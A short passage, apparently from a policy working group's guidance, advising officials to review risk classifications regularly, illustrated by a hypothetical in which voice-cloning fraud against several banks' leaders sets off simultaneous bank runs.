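The working group advises officials to regularly review where they have placed each risk, because a local harm can become a widespread one. For example, if criminals used cloned voices to impersonate the heads of several large banks on the same morning, frightened customers might withdraw their money from all of those banks before a hotline for victims could help.
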